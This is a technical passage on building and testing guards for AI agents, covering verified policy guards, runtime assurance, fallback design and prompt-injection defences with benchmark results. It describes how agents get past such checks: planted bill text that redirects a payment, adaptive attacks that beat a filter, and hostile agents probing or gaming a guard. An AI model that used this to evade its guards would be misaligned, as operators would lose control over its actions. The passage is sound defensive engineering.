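seL4 can keep an agent's program away from the guard's memory, but it has no information about payments or suppliers. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, apply proof to the decision itself. Agenra is a policy language for agents with a guard that enforces it. They wrote the core of the guard in Lean, the language of *Tether*'s proofs, and the functions they reason about are the ones that run.

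In the main example, an agent may read a private report, extract its public fields with a tool called Sanitize, and send the result to Alice once. The policy gives every value a label with a sensitivity level *s*, a set of categories *C* and a mark *t* for whether its source is trusted. When a tool combines two values, the result has the label

(max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂, *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂).

A value computed from two inputs takes the higher sensitivity of the two and all of their categories, and it counts as trusted only if both inputs did. *Flow rules* specify where data with each label may go, for example that only public data may go to the mail system. *Origin rules* specify which tool must have produced a value, and *history rules* can require an earlier step such as a review.

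The policy also contains two lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application, and every effect needs a permission from both. Each permission names an action, the resources it may affect, any limits on the details, and how often the agent may use it. Alice's address can be a placeholder that only a designated directory lookup may fill. If a later lookup returns a different address, Agenra cancels the placeholder for the rest of the task.

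The Lean core checks each call and deducts one use from both lists before the tool runs. It does not restore the use if the call fails, since a message reported as failed may still have been sent. These limits count actions, not dollars, so they cannot directly represent the $50,000 daily total. The operator could allow five payments of up to $10,000 each, which would stay within the total but block the day's other 395 payments.

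Subject to their assumptions, the proofs establish the following:

- Permissions on both lists cover every effect that the guard allows, and the agent never exceeds the limit on any of them.
- A placeholder's address always comes from the designated lookup.
- An argument with an origin rule always comes from the required tool.
- Confidential data does not leave unless it passes through a declared release, such as Sanitize.
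- A person's approval applies to one exact call and works at most once.

Shivakumar and colleagues also prove results about changing a policy, which can have unexpected effects. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. The operator then extends the first permission to cover one deletion of either file. The guard always applies the first permission that fits, so if the agent deletes A first, it uses up the extended permission. It can then no longer delete B, which the original policy allowed, but it can delete A a second time, which the original policy forbade.

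Agenra can certify that a new policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. In a test of 51 policy changes, it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote these changes themselves, so the result does not show how often real changes would qualify. A certified change may still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two preserves every old sequence but lets the agent send the report twice.

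### What Agenra still trusts

The verified core depends on much unverified software. Python code translates the policy, passes calls to the core and runs the tools. If this code checked one payment and sent another, the wrong payment would go out even though the proofs were still true. Shivakumar and colleagues list these parts as trusted, along with the message format between Python and Lean, the Lean compiler and its runtime. The tools must also do what the policy declares and report all the data they use. For example, Sanitize must remove the secrets from the data, not just change its label to "public".

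The boundary between agent and guard is also weak. The agent refers to stored values through Python objects that it is not supposed to forge, but Shivakumar and colleagues state that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. The operator would therefore still have to run the agent in a separate process or on another machine.

The proofs also assume that the guard handles one call at a time, from the check until it has processed the tool's result, and a lock enforces this. At one payment every 72 seconds, the invoice agent could easily wait for the bank each time, but a payment held until 16:00 would block all the others unless the policy counted the call as complete once the payment was queued. The lock covers only one running copy of the guard. If the operator started a second copy for reliability, each would keep its own counts, and together they could allow twice the limit.

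The tests with live agents give little evidence of what the proofs add. One language model, Qwen, sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attacks without a guard and in none under Agenra, but the researchers' ordinary handwritten guard also stopped every attack. The case for the verified core therefore depends on attacks that nobody has tried yet, against which proof ought to be better than testing.

### Cedar: testing the program against a model

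Agenra runs the code that its makers proved correct. Cedar's developers instead wrote a 1,673-line model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, such as that a policy forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. Amazon's customers run a separate 15,693-line Rust program. The developers considered running the Lean code itself but decided against it because Lean has few libraries and few experienced programmers, and faults in the code it generates are hard to trace.

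The developers use *differential testing* to check that the model and the Rust program agree. Every day they generate millions of random policies and requests and run them through both. If the answers differ, at least one of the two is wrong. In one case, the Rust program accepted network addresses containing octal (base 8) numbers and the model did not. In another, the model wrongly rejected a valid address. The two also disagreed about the length of a string, because one counted bytes and the other counted characters. The developers concluded that the string-length feature would confuse users too, and dropped it.

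Writing the proofs exposed four bugs. Random testing found another 21, ten by comparing the program with the model and the rest by checking general properties, such as whether the program can print a policy and read it back unchanged.

Random testing missed at least nine other bugs. One made the policy checker run forever on certain inputs, which the tests almost never produced. The developers found it while trying to prove that the checker always finishes. Another was in how the Rust program decides whether something belongs to a group, which is worrying because the program controls access. Tests can reach high coverage and still leave such gaps. One generator made the tests run every line of the targeted code, yet many of its inputs only exercised error handling. Another produced conditions that were just "true" or "false" more than a third of the time.

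Parsers are the usual target for *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs. Cedar's parser has no model to compare it with. Testing it on random bytes revealed no faults, while printing valid policies and parsing the output revealed six. Both methods missed crashes on certain malformed policies, probably because random bytes rarely resemble a policy and the other method never produced a malformed one. The builder of a guard should therefore also test its parser on slightly damaged copies of valid proposals, such as ones that leave out the amount or give it twice.

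### What each method establishes

*Bounded model checking* is more thorough than random testing because it tries every sequence of steps up to a chosen length, using a simplified model of the outside world. Agenra includes such a search, which took 0.8 seconds on the report task to check all sequences of up to six events and visited about 67,000 states. Checking up to eight events took 154 seconds and visited 12 million states. The search also looks for a sequence that completes the task, because a guard that refuses everything would otherwise pass. It found none at lengths of four and five, so the lack of violations at those lengths was not evidence that the guard was correct.

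A bounded search can miss a serious fault. If the invoice guard's builder forgot the $50,000 daily limit, a search that stopped at five payments would find no problem, because five payments of $10,000 only reach the limit and it takes a sixth to exceed it.

A proof avoids the bound by reasoning about a single step. The day's total starts at zero, which is within the limit. If the total is within the limit before a payment, the guard allows the payment only when the new total is also within it. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of payments. The builder only has to check this one step for every possible total and amount.

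| Method | What a clean result establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The code meets its specification for every input and any number of steps | The specification and the assumptions |
| Bounded model checking | The model contains no violation up to the chosen length | Longer sequences, and anything the model leaves out |
| Differential testing | The program and the model agreed on every input tried | Rare inputs, and mistakes common to both |
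| Fuzzing a parser | No input tried caused a crash or broke a stated property | Untried inputs, and wrong readings that break no stated property |

Teams can combine these methods and limit proof to the parts where a fault would do the most harm, as the Unfireable Safety Kernel does with one small function. For the payment guard, it seems sensible to prove the decision step, which is short and has an obvious specification, and to fuzz the request parser, which is the code that a hostile agent can reach most directly.

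### Proving the wrong policy

A verified guard will still enforce a policy that is wrong. Agenra's first policy for the report task allowed only public data to go to Alice, but omitted the rule that the message had to come from Sanitize. The agent could therefore have sent her any public text, including text written by an attacker. Nobody exploited this gap during the live trials. When Shivakumar and colleagues later replayed their recorded calls, the verified guard allowed five such messages and their hand-written guard allowed none.

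They added the missing rule, which blocked all five. But the new rule checks only that Sanitize produced the message, so an agent could run an attacker's text through Sanitize and send the result. Blocking that requires a second rule about what goes into Sanitize. Each version of the policy was precise and the guard enforced it correctly, but neither the first nor the second quite matched what its writers wanted.

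Heiser makes the same point about seL4. People's expectations of a specification are informal, so no proof can show that it meets all of them. Developers can prove that the specification has particular properties, as they did with integrity, but only properties that somebody thought to state. *Tether*'s Lean proofs have the same limit.

The accident with the recorded calls suggests a check that takes little effort. The invoice operator could ask two people to write the payment rules separately from the same description, then run a month of recorded proposals through both versions and look at every disagreement. If one person forgot to block duplicate invoices, the versions would disagree on any duplicate in the records. This method misses mistakes that both people make, so it is worth adding some invented proposals that ought to be refused.

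### Making the guard smaller

The easiest code to remove is the request parser. The guard can require the canonical form's four fields to arrive as exactly 24 bytes: 4 for the supplier, 8 for the amount, 4 for the currency and 8 for the invoice. It then only has to check the length and read four numbers at known positions. This format prevents missing or repeated amounts, along with most of the other malformed requests that a builder would otherwise have to test.

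The agent will still produce text, so a program outside the guard has to convert it into those 24 bytes. That program can be as large as necessary because the guard checks the result against the supplier list, the purchase order and the limits. If the converter turns $840 into $8,400, the amount no longer matches the purchase order and the guard refuses it. Agenra uses a similar division for policy changes. A Python program searches for an argument that the new policy preserves the old sequences, and the Lean core checks it, so a bug in the search cannot lead to a false certificate.

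Moving code out of the guard reduces the trusted computing base only if the guard can check that code's output. Suppose the operator moves the currency conversion to another program, and the guard accepts the dollar amount it returns without checking it. The guard is shorter, but the other program could report a $12,000 payment as $9,000, so the conversion code is still part of the trusted computing base.

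Plug-ins undo most of this work, because each one adds code that the guard's review did not cover. Agenra's strict mode rejects policies that need extra Python checks, while its compatibility mode accepts them for users who want more features. An operator who relies on a verified core should think carefully before switching to compatibility mode.

Settings also add code. LionsOS avoids many of them because each policy is written into a small component, which developers replace when their needs change. Heiser compares its 569-line Ethernet driver, written by a second-year student, with the 4,775-line Linux driver for the same hardware. The invoice guard's $10,000 limit could likewise be written into its code. Changing the limit would then require a new signed version of the program, which is slow, but a payment limit should not change often.

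Users will ask for much more than this, such as different limits for each department, exceptions at the end of the quarter, and approval rules that depend on who is on holiday. These are reasonable requests, and a guard that ignores them will produce false refusals until somebody finds a way around it.

The invoice company can satisfy most of these requests by putting a second, larger policy engine in front of the guard. Like a model that can only add refusals, the engine can block payments but cannot approve one that the guard's own rules forbid. A bug in the engine could let through a payment that breaks a department's rule, but not one that breaks the guard's $10,000 limit. The company can also change the holiday rota without changing the guard.

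## Choosing what happens when the guard refuses or breaks

Even a guard with a proven core will sometimes refuse legitimate payments, lose power or run on faulty hardware. The operator should decide in advance what happens when the guard refuses, when it does not answer and when it answers wrongly, because each case needs a different response.

A refusal usually means that the guard is working. The guard should give the agent a short reason, such as "over the payment limit", and add the proposal to a list for a clerk, while the agent continues with other invoices. The reason reveals little, since the design already assumes that a hostile agent has learned the rules. A long run of refusals, such as 20 in an hour, may mean that the agent is searching for a way around the guard. A clerk should then be alerted and can pause the agent if necessary, because the fixed limits still hold in the meantime.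 If the refusals stopped all payments automatically, a fraudster could halt the company's payments by emailing 20 bad invoices.

If the guard does not respond, the agent should treat that as a refusal. The invoice guard needs no extra code for this because nobody can pay without the bank key, which only the guard holds. Some systems also let the agent start only if the guard is running. If a crash happens while an order is on its way to the bank, the order's outcome is unknown and staff have to settle it separately.

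Wrong answers are harder to notice than no answer, especially when the guard allows a payment it should have refused. The builder can prevent some wrong answers by making the guard check its own records and stop when it finds an error. For example, the day's total should always lie between $0 and $50,000, so a guard that finds any other value should stop and alert someone. Other wrong answers can only be caught by a check outside the guard, such as the bank's own daily limit.

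### When doing nothing is safe

Failing closed, or refusing everything while the guard is down, costs the invoice company little. Suppose the guard breaks at 9:00 and staff repair it at 13:00, delaying 200 payments over half of an eight-hour day. If one in 20 is due that day and each late payment costs $40, the outage costs $400. A guard that failed open, allowing everything while it was broken, would expose the whole account for four hours. Failing closed also suits deletions, because keeping a file for another afternoon costs almost nothing and losing it may be permanent.

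This reasoning assumes that nothing bad happens while the guarded system does nothing. That is often false for machines:

| Guarded system | If the guard blocks every command | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | The money stays in the account and some bills are late | None needed |
| Car on a motorway | The car keeps its last speed and steering, or stops in front of the traffic behind it | Slow down and pull over |
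| Aeroplane | It flies on with nobody correcting its course | Hold its height and circle |
| Chemical reactor | Cooling may stop while the reaction still produces heat | Shut off the ingredients and keep cooling |

Stopping these systems has its own risks, so the designer has to choose a safe state and a way to reach it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that a car or a helicopter-like aircraft can come to rest in a safe place. Because a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, its safe state may be a circle it can fly repeatedly. A spacecraft's may be an orbit that keeps clear of other objects.

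### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* gives an automated system a fallback. A complex, unverified controller does the normal work, and a monitor switches control to a simple, verified controller when the complex one is about to make the system unsafe. Designs that monitor and correct an untrusted controller are called *runtime assurance*.

Lui Sha described the architecture in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

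Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a checker confirms that the result contains the same items in the right order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the original list, so the final result is correct even when the fast program fails.

A car is harder to protect because nobody can rerun a crash. The monitor has to switch before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it has broken no rule, but it can no longer stop. They therefore distinguish the states that the rules allow from the smaller set of *safe* states, from which the fallback can keep the system within the rules indefinitely. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*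 (2022) expresses the switching rule like this:

command sent = the proposed command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise, the fallback's command

### Working out when to switch

Suppose a car is heading towards a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, and its fallback is to brake with deceleration *b*. The reaction time *τ* includes the wait until the monitor's next check, the switch itself and the time the brakes need to take hold. If the speed stays constant during the reaction time, the monitor may leave the untrusted controller in charge only while the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

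*d* > *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*).

The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres. If the monitor switched at 40 metres from the obstacle, the car would travel 10 metres before braking and hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

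The untrusted controller might also accelerate during that half-second. If the car can accelerate at *a*, the condition becomes

*d* > *vτ* + *aτ*²/2 + (*v* + *aτ*)²/(2*b*).

With *a* = 3 m/s², the required distance rises from 50 to about 57 metres. It depends heavily on speed and on the road:

| Speed | Dry road (*b* = 5 m/s²) | Wet road (*b* = 3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 57 m | 87 m |
| 30 m/s | 115 m | 181 m |

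If the monitor cannot detect whether the road is wet, it has to use the larger distances for a wet road, so it will brake far earlier than necessary on a dry one. The designer also has to add a margin for errors in measuring speed and distance.

The quality of the fallback limits what the main controller may do. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this limit for mobile robots by preparing several fallback controllers and choosing among them to suit the situation. They report that their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

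A fallback does not always need to be proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that run-time checks can replace that proof, so the fallback can be a neural network or another controller that works well but is hard to verify. The checking code is then the part that is verified, and it must correctly predict where the fallback's commands would lead.

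Near the boundary, a monitor may switch between the main controller and the fallback many times a second, which can wear out machinery and alarm passengers. Hobbs and colleagues describe *latched* systems, which keep the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, such as a person's approval. A latch is also sensible if the main controller may be hostile, because a hostile controller could behave well briefly to regain control.

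A command that avoids the next collision may still leave the system without enough resources to finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore also checks whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to complete the mission. An invoice guard could similarly keep $5,000 of each day's allowance for urgent bills.

### What the aircraft standard requires

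ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (revised 2021), is a runtime assurance standard written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It requires two boundaries. The monitor switches to the fallback at the inner boundary, and crossing the outer boundary means that the protection has failed. The gap between the two must be wide enough for the recovery, and the designer must account for all the time from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

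Protection exists only where both the monitor and a fallback work:

protected region = (region covered by any monitor) ∩ (region covered by any fallback)

If a monitor can detect a dangerous descent at any height but recovery needs 100 metres, the aircraft has no protection below 100 metres. The standard allows designers to rely on runtime assurance only inside the protected region. It also requires them to detect and handle failures of the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed main controller.

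The standard leaves the limit on false alarms to each aircraft's specification. A manufacturer that meets the standard has therefore addressed the right questions, but someone still has to judge whether its numbers are good enough.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the student's instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control, rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

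Auto GCAS is a runtime assurance system in which the human pilot is the untrusted controller. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow during a recovery and compares that path with a digital terrain map. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the terrain.

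Air Combat Command reports that tests of Auto GCAS over 103 flights produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory helped develop the system, but these saves happened in real emergencies, which makes them better evidence than most guards have. They do not show how often the system pulled up needlessly or failed to act. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the deaths from flying a working aircraft into the ground.

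The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" last. During development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. So in 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

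When a supporting part such as the navigation unit fails, Auto GCAS does not attempt a recovery, because a faulty unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot then flies without protection, as pilots did before 2014. This is reasonable because the pilot is nearly always competent and wants to survive. It would be a poor choice for a guard over a hostile agent, which could disable a supporting part and then act without restriction. If the monitor of a self-driving car breaks, the trusted fallback should probably take over and stop the car somewhere safe.

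### Safety systems in chemical plants

Chemical plants often keep their protective equipment separate from the computers that run the process. A *safety instrumented system* consists of a sensor, a small logic unit and a device, such as a valve, that puts the plant into a safe state. The controllers in the Triton attack were the logic units of such a system. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries.

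For systems that rarely have to act, both standards use the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the system does not act when a dangerous condition arises. The main concern is unnoticed failures, such as a valve that has been stuck open since the last test.

Suppose a system develops such failures at a rate *λ* of 2 per million hours, and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours (*T*). Under the usual model, which the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* also gives, the chance that a device still works after time *t* is *e*^(−*λt*). For small values, the chance that it has failed is therefore about *λt*. This rises from zero just after a test to *λT* just before the next, so its average over the year is

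*λT*/2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088.

The system would fail to act on about one demand in 114, or a probability of about 0.009. IEC 61508 puts this in the second of its four *safety integrity levels*, which covers failure probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01.

Now suppose the plant installs two channels, each with its own sensor, logic unit and valve, and either can shut the process down. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time *t* is (*λt*)², which averages (*λT*)²/3 over the year, or about 0.0001. But some causes disable both channels at once, such as a technician who sets both sensors wrongly. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, the average becomes

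(0.95*λT*)²/3 + 0.05*λT*/2 ≈ 0.00009 + 0.00044 = 0.00053.

The second channel makes the system about 16 times more reliable, but shared causes now account for 83% of the remaining risk. A third channel would reduce the total risk only to about 0.00044. Testing both channels twice a year would reduce it to about 0.00024 and might well cost less.

This calculation assumes that every test finds every failure and that repairs take no time. It also covers only random hardware failures. A software fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it, so a failure rate per hour does not describe it. If both channels run the same program, they have the same fault. The standards deal with software mainly through requirements for how people specify, write, review and test it.

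The average probability of failure on demand also assumes that demands arrive at times unrelated to failures, but an attacker can disable the protection and then create the dangerous condition. The chance of failure on that demand is close to 1, whatever the hardware's failure rate. A probability of failure on demand of 0.0005 for an invoice guard therefore indicates very little about how it would withstand a hostile agent.

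### Two guards instead of one

The operator can run two guards and require both to allow a payment, or accept the permission of either. The plant with two channels corresponds to requiring both, since either channel can stop the process. Suppose each guard wrongly allows 1% of forbidden payments and wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule for allowing a payment | Forbidden payments allowed | Legitimate payments refused | False refusals per 400 payments |
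|---|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | 1% | 2% | 8 |
| Two guards, both must allow | 0.01% | 3.96% | 16 |
| Two guards, one suffices | 1.99% | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| Three guards, two must allow | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.5 |

Requiring permission from both guards makes missed violations much rarer but nearly doubles the needless stops. It also makes outages more common, because payments stop whenever either guard is down. If permission from one guard is enough, payments continue when the other breaks, but an attacker only has to fool one of them. Requiring permission from two of three guards is better than relying on a single guard, both for keeping payments running and for catching violations, which is why plants use this arrangement where a needless shutdown is expensive.

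These gains largely disappear if the guards are copies of the same program. If a programming mistake makes one copy accept a payment of minus $9,000, all three will accept it. Copies still protect against broken hardware. Only guards that run different programs can protect against a programming mistake, and even then the separate teams that write them may misread a policy in the same way.

Writing different programs also divides the budget. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lecture slides on Sha's paper of the same name, reports Sha's finding that splitting resources to gain diversity can make a system more or less reliable, depending on its architecture. According to Sha, a simple and reliable core matters most. Two guards that each received half the review time may be worse than one that two people checked line by line.

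For the invoice company, the bank's daily limit is a cheap second guard that each payment must also pass. Someone else wrote it, it runs elsewhere, and it enforces only one rule. To shorten outages, the company could keep a spare machine with a copy of its own guard. The spare has to use the current daily total or refuse payments until staff have rebuilt that total, as they would after restoring a backup.

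### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security program that detects and blocks attacks, crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations that provide important services.

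CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the sensor's code and the patterns that the sensor compares with activity on a computer. CrowdStrike sends out these patterns in frequent updates. In February 2024, the company added a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

The mistake stayed hidden for months because every early pattern and all 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, which was past the end of its list, and crashed.

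Part of the sensor runs inside the operating system's kernel, so its crash brought down the whole computer. CrowdStrike runs it there so that it can monitor all activity and block malicious programs before they run. It also starts early in the boot process. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for repairing machines by hand, and about 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July.

Several layers of checking failed. The program that validated the new pattern also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, and the sensor did not check the length of its list before reading from it. Microsoft had certified each new version of the sensor with the patterns current at the time, but not later patterns, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data rather than code. Data that changes what a program in the kernel does can crash the machine just as new code can, so a guard's builder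 should test a new policy file as carefully as a new version of the guard.

The sensor took down the computers it was supposed to protect, stopping all their harmless work, instead of failing closed or switching to a safe fallback. If the invoice guard ran inside the kernel of the company's main server, a bad supplier list could stop the company's email and accounts too. If the guard ran on a separate machine, the same fault would stop only payments.

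### Staged updates and a safe last version

CrowdStrike has since added the missing length check and tests that require a specific value in every field. It now sends each new set of patterns to a small group of machines and then to successively larger groups, waiting between groups and withdrawing the update if a problem appears. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

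A company with only one guard can still introduce a new policy in stages. For the first day, a copy of the guard could apply the new policy to real proposals while the guard itself still enforces the old one. Staff then review every payment for which the two policies give different results. Next, the guard could apply the new policy to payments under $100 and, after a few days without problems, to all payments.

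Staging delays protection. CrowdStrike had good reason to send patterns out quickly, because attackers were already using the methods the patterns described. The payment operator can make this trade-off separately for each kind of change. A higher limit can wait a week, but removing a fraudulent supplier needs only one signature and should take effect at once.

The guard should also keep the last policy version that worked. When a new version arrives, the guard can load it separately and test it on a few proposals, such as an ordinary $840 payment it must allow and a $10,001 payment it must refuse. If the new version crashes or gives a wrong answer, the guard keeps using the old one and alerts staff.

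This is compatible with the rule that the guard must never accept an older policy, provided the guard raises its stored version number only after the new version passes the tests. Until then, version 42 is the current policy and version 43 is a candidate. Once the number goes up, the guard never returns to version 42 by itself.

Falling back to the last working version is not always safe. If version 43 removes supplier 117 for fraud but fails to load, version 42 will still allow payments to that supplier. Whoever makes an urgent removal should therefore check that the guard reports the new version as active, and stop all payments if it does not.

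## Testing the guard and measuring what it costs

Normal use reveals little about whether the guard would stop a forbidden payment, so the operator has to attack it before it handles real money and again after every change. The safest target is a second account that the company owns and leaves off the supplier list, because a successful attack then only moves a dollar from one company account to another.

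The tests below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, because there is little point in hiring skilled attackers while an old bank key still works.

| Test | What the testers do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Route coverage | Try to pay $1 to the unlisted account by every route on the inventory | The money moves |
| Malformed requests | Send damaged, incomplete and nonsensical proposals | The guard allows one, crashes, or changes its records after refusing |
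| Loss of the guard | Stop it, disconnect it, fill its disk and set back its clock, including halfway through a payment | A payment goes out while the guard is down, or the day's total is too low after a restart |
| Simultaneous requests | Send 50 proposals at once that fit the daily limit singly but not together | Orders to the bank exceed $50,000, or the guard pays an invoice twice |
| Replay | Run a month of logged proposals through a fresh copy of the guard | Any decision differs from the log |
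| Informed attackers | Give a team the policy, the code and full control of the agent | A forbidden payment goes out |

Testers should repeat the route tests while the guard restarts and while staff install an update. Each batch of malformed requests should also include some valid requests that the guard must allow.

Timing errors appear rarely, so one clean run of the simultaneous test is weak evidence that the guard has none. If an error lets an extra payment through once in 1,000 runs, 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time, but 5,000 runs, which software can do overnight, will miss it less than 1% of the time.

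A month of replay covers about 12,000 proposals. The replay should run on a different machine with a different clock setting, since two runs on the same machine could agree just because both depend on something about that machine.

For the last test, the team should replace the agent with its own program, which can propose anything the team chooses, so that the result does not depend on how well the language model behaves. The team will probably also find harmful payments that the policy permits, such as paying for a duplicate order. Those are faults in the policy, so the operator should record them separately and correct the policy.

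### What a clean result proves

Suppose an attack of some kind succeeds with probability *p*, and the testers try it *n* times without success. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the result has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a hostile agent that makes 400 attempts a day would get about four payments through each day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would require 30,000 failed attacks in a row.

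Repeated runs of one test scenario tend to end the same way, so counting them as independent trials can understate the risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests of a setting in which a classifier, instead of the user, checks the coding agent's actions. An outside company ran 72 scenarios ten times each against each of three Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. When no attempt succeeds in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. That bound is 0.4% if all 720 attempts are counted and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios are, and the higher figure is safer to plan with.

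The bound also applies only to the kind of attack tested. The benchmark's original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), warned that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, and recommended testing with attacks that adapt to the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter that removes sentences resembling planted instructions before the agent reads them. None of 389 standard attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, which suggests a success rate below 0.8%. After a language model rewrote the attacks over six rounds, using only feedback on whether each attempt had worked, 28.0% succeeded.

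In one of those successful attacks, the planted text looked like an ordinary bill with a new account number, so the filter passed it and the agent paid. The invoice guard would refuse that payment however the bill was worded, because it takes the account number from the supplier list. Where a fixed rule decides whether an action is allowed, a proof or an exhaustive test of the rule is stronger evidence than thousands of failed attacks, and the attacks then mostly test the proof's assumptions.

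### What to count

Published tests of agent defences usually report two figures. *Attack success* is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *Benign task completion* is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes when nobody is attacking. An operator also needs the *false refusal rate*, the share of legitimate actions that the guard blocks.

A low false refusal rate can still disrupt many long tasks. If a guard wrongly refuses 2% of actions and a task takes 20 actions, about a third of tasks will have at least one false refusal. Readers of a published rate therefore need to know whether it counts individual actions or, like Tether's, whole runs.

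Testers need to compare the attack success rate with the guard to the rate for the same agent without it. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, only 0.3% of the standard attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence, so even a useless guard around that model would have appeared to stop nearly all of them.

The choice of tasks also affects the results, and a vendor who tests only fully specified requests will get flattering ones. With no defence, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user's request specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to read details from a document (such as the payee in "pay this invoice"), and 87.5% when the agent had to find out from the document what to do. The last figure is based on only 24 cases, but the order is plausible.

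### How Progent and CaMeL work

Progent and CaMeL both protect agents against planted instructions, but their drawbacks differ greatly. *Progent* (2025) wraps the agent's tools and refuses any call that its rules do not allow. A language model writes these rules from the user's request and can revise them after each tool returns a result. If a user asks the agent to pay the December bill, the rules might permit reading the bill and sending a payment, but not changing the account's password.

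However, the payee's name is in the bill, so the rules may have to change after the agent reads the bill. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that text planted in a tool's result can cause this update to loosen the rules too much.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values such as an amount or a name. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that an interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies a policy before every tool call.

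CaMeL writes the program before the model reads an invoice, so neither a malicious instruction in the invoice nor a legitimate surprise can add a step to the task. The agent therefore fails at tasks that need a change of plan, which explains most of the difference in usefulness between CaMeL and Progent. Progent adjusts its rules as the work proceeds, which keeps the agent useful but leaves attackers an opening that CaMeL closes.

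### How the defences compare

Hempel and colleagues compared both systems with KAIROS, their guard that holds doubtful effects until a separate judge decides. They ran AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They also tested KAIROS on AutoDojo, which adapts its attacks to the defence, and on AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks from Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*. Each cell below gives attack success, then benign task completion:

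| Defence | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0%, 82.7% | 52.4%, 66.7% | 37.8%, 53.3% |
| Progent | 11.5%, 78.2% | 7.7%, 63.2% | 1.7%, 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2%, 38.0% | 0.0%, 26.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
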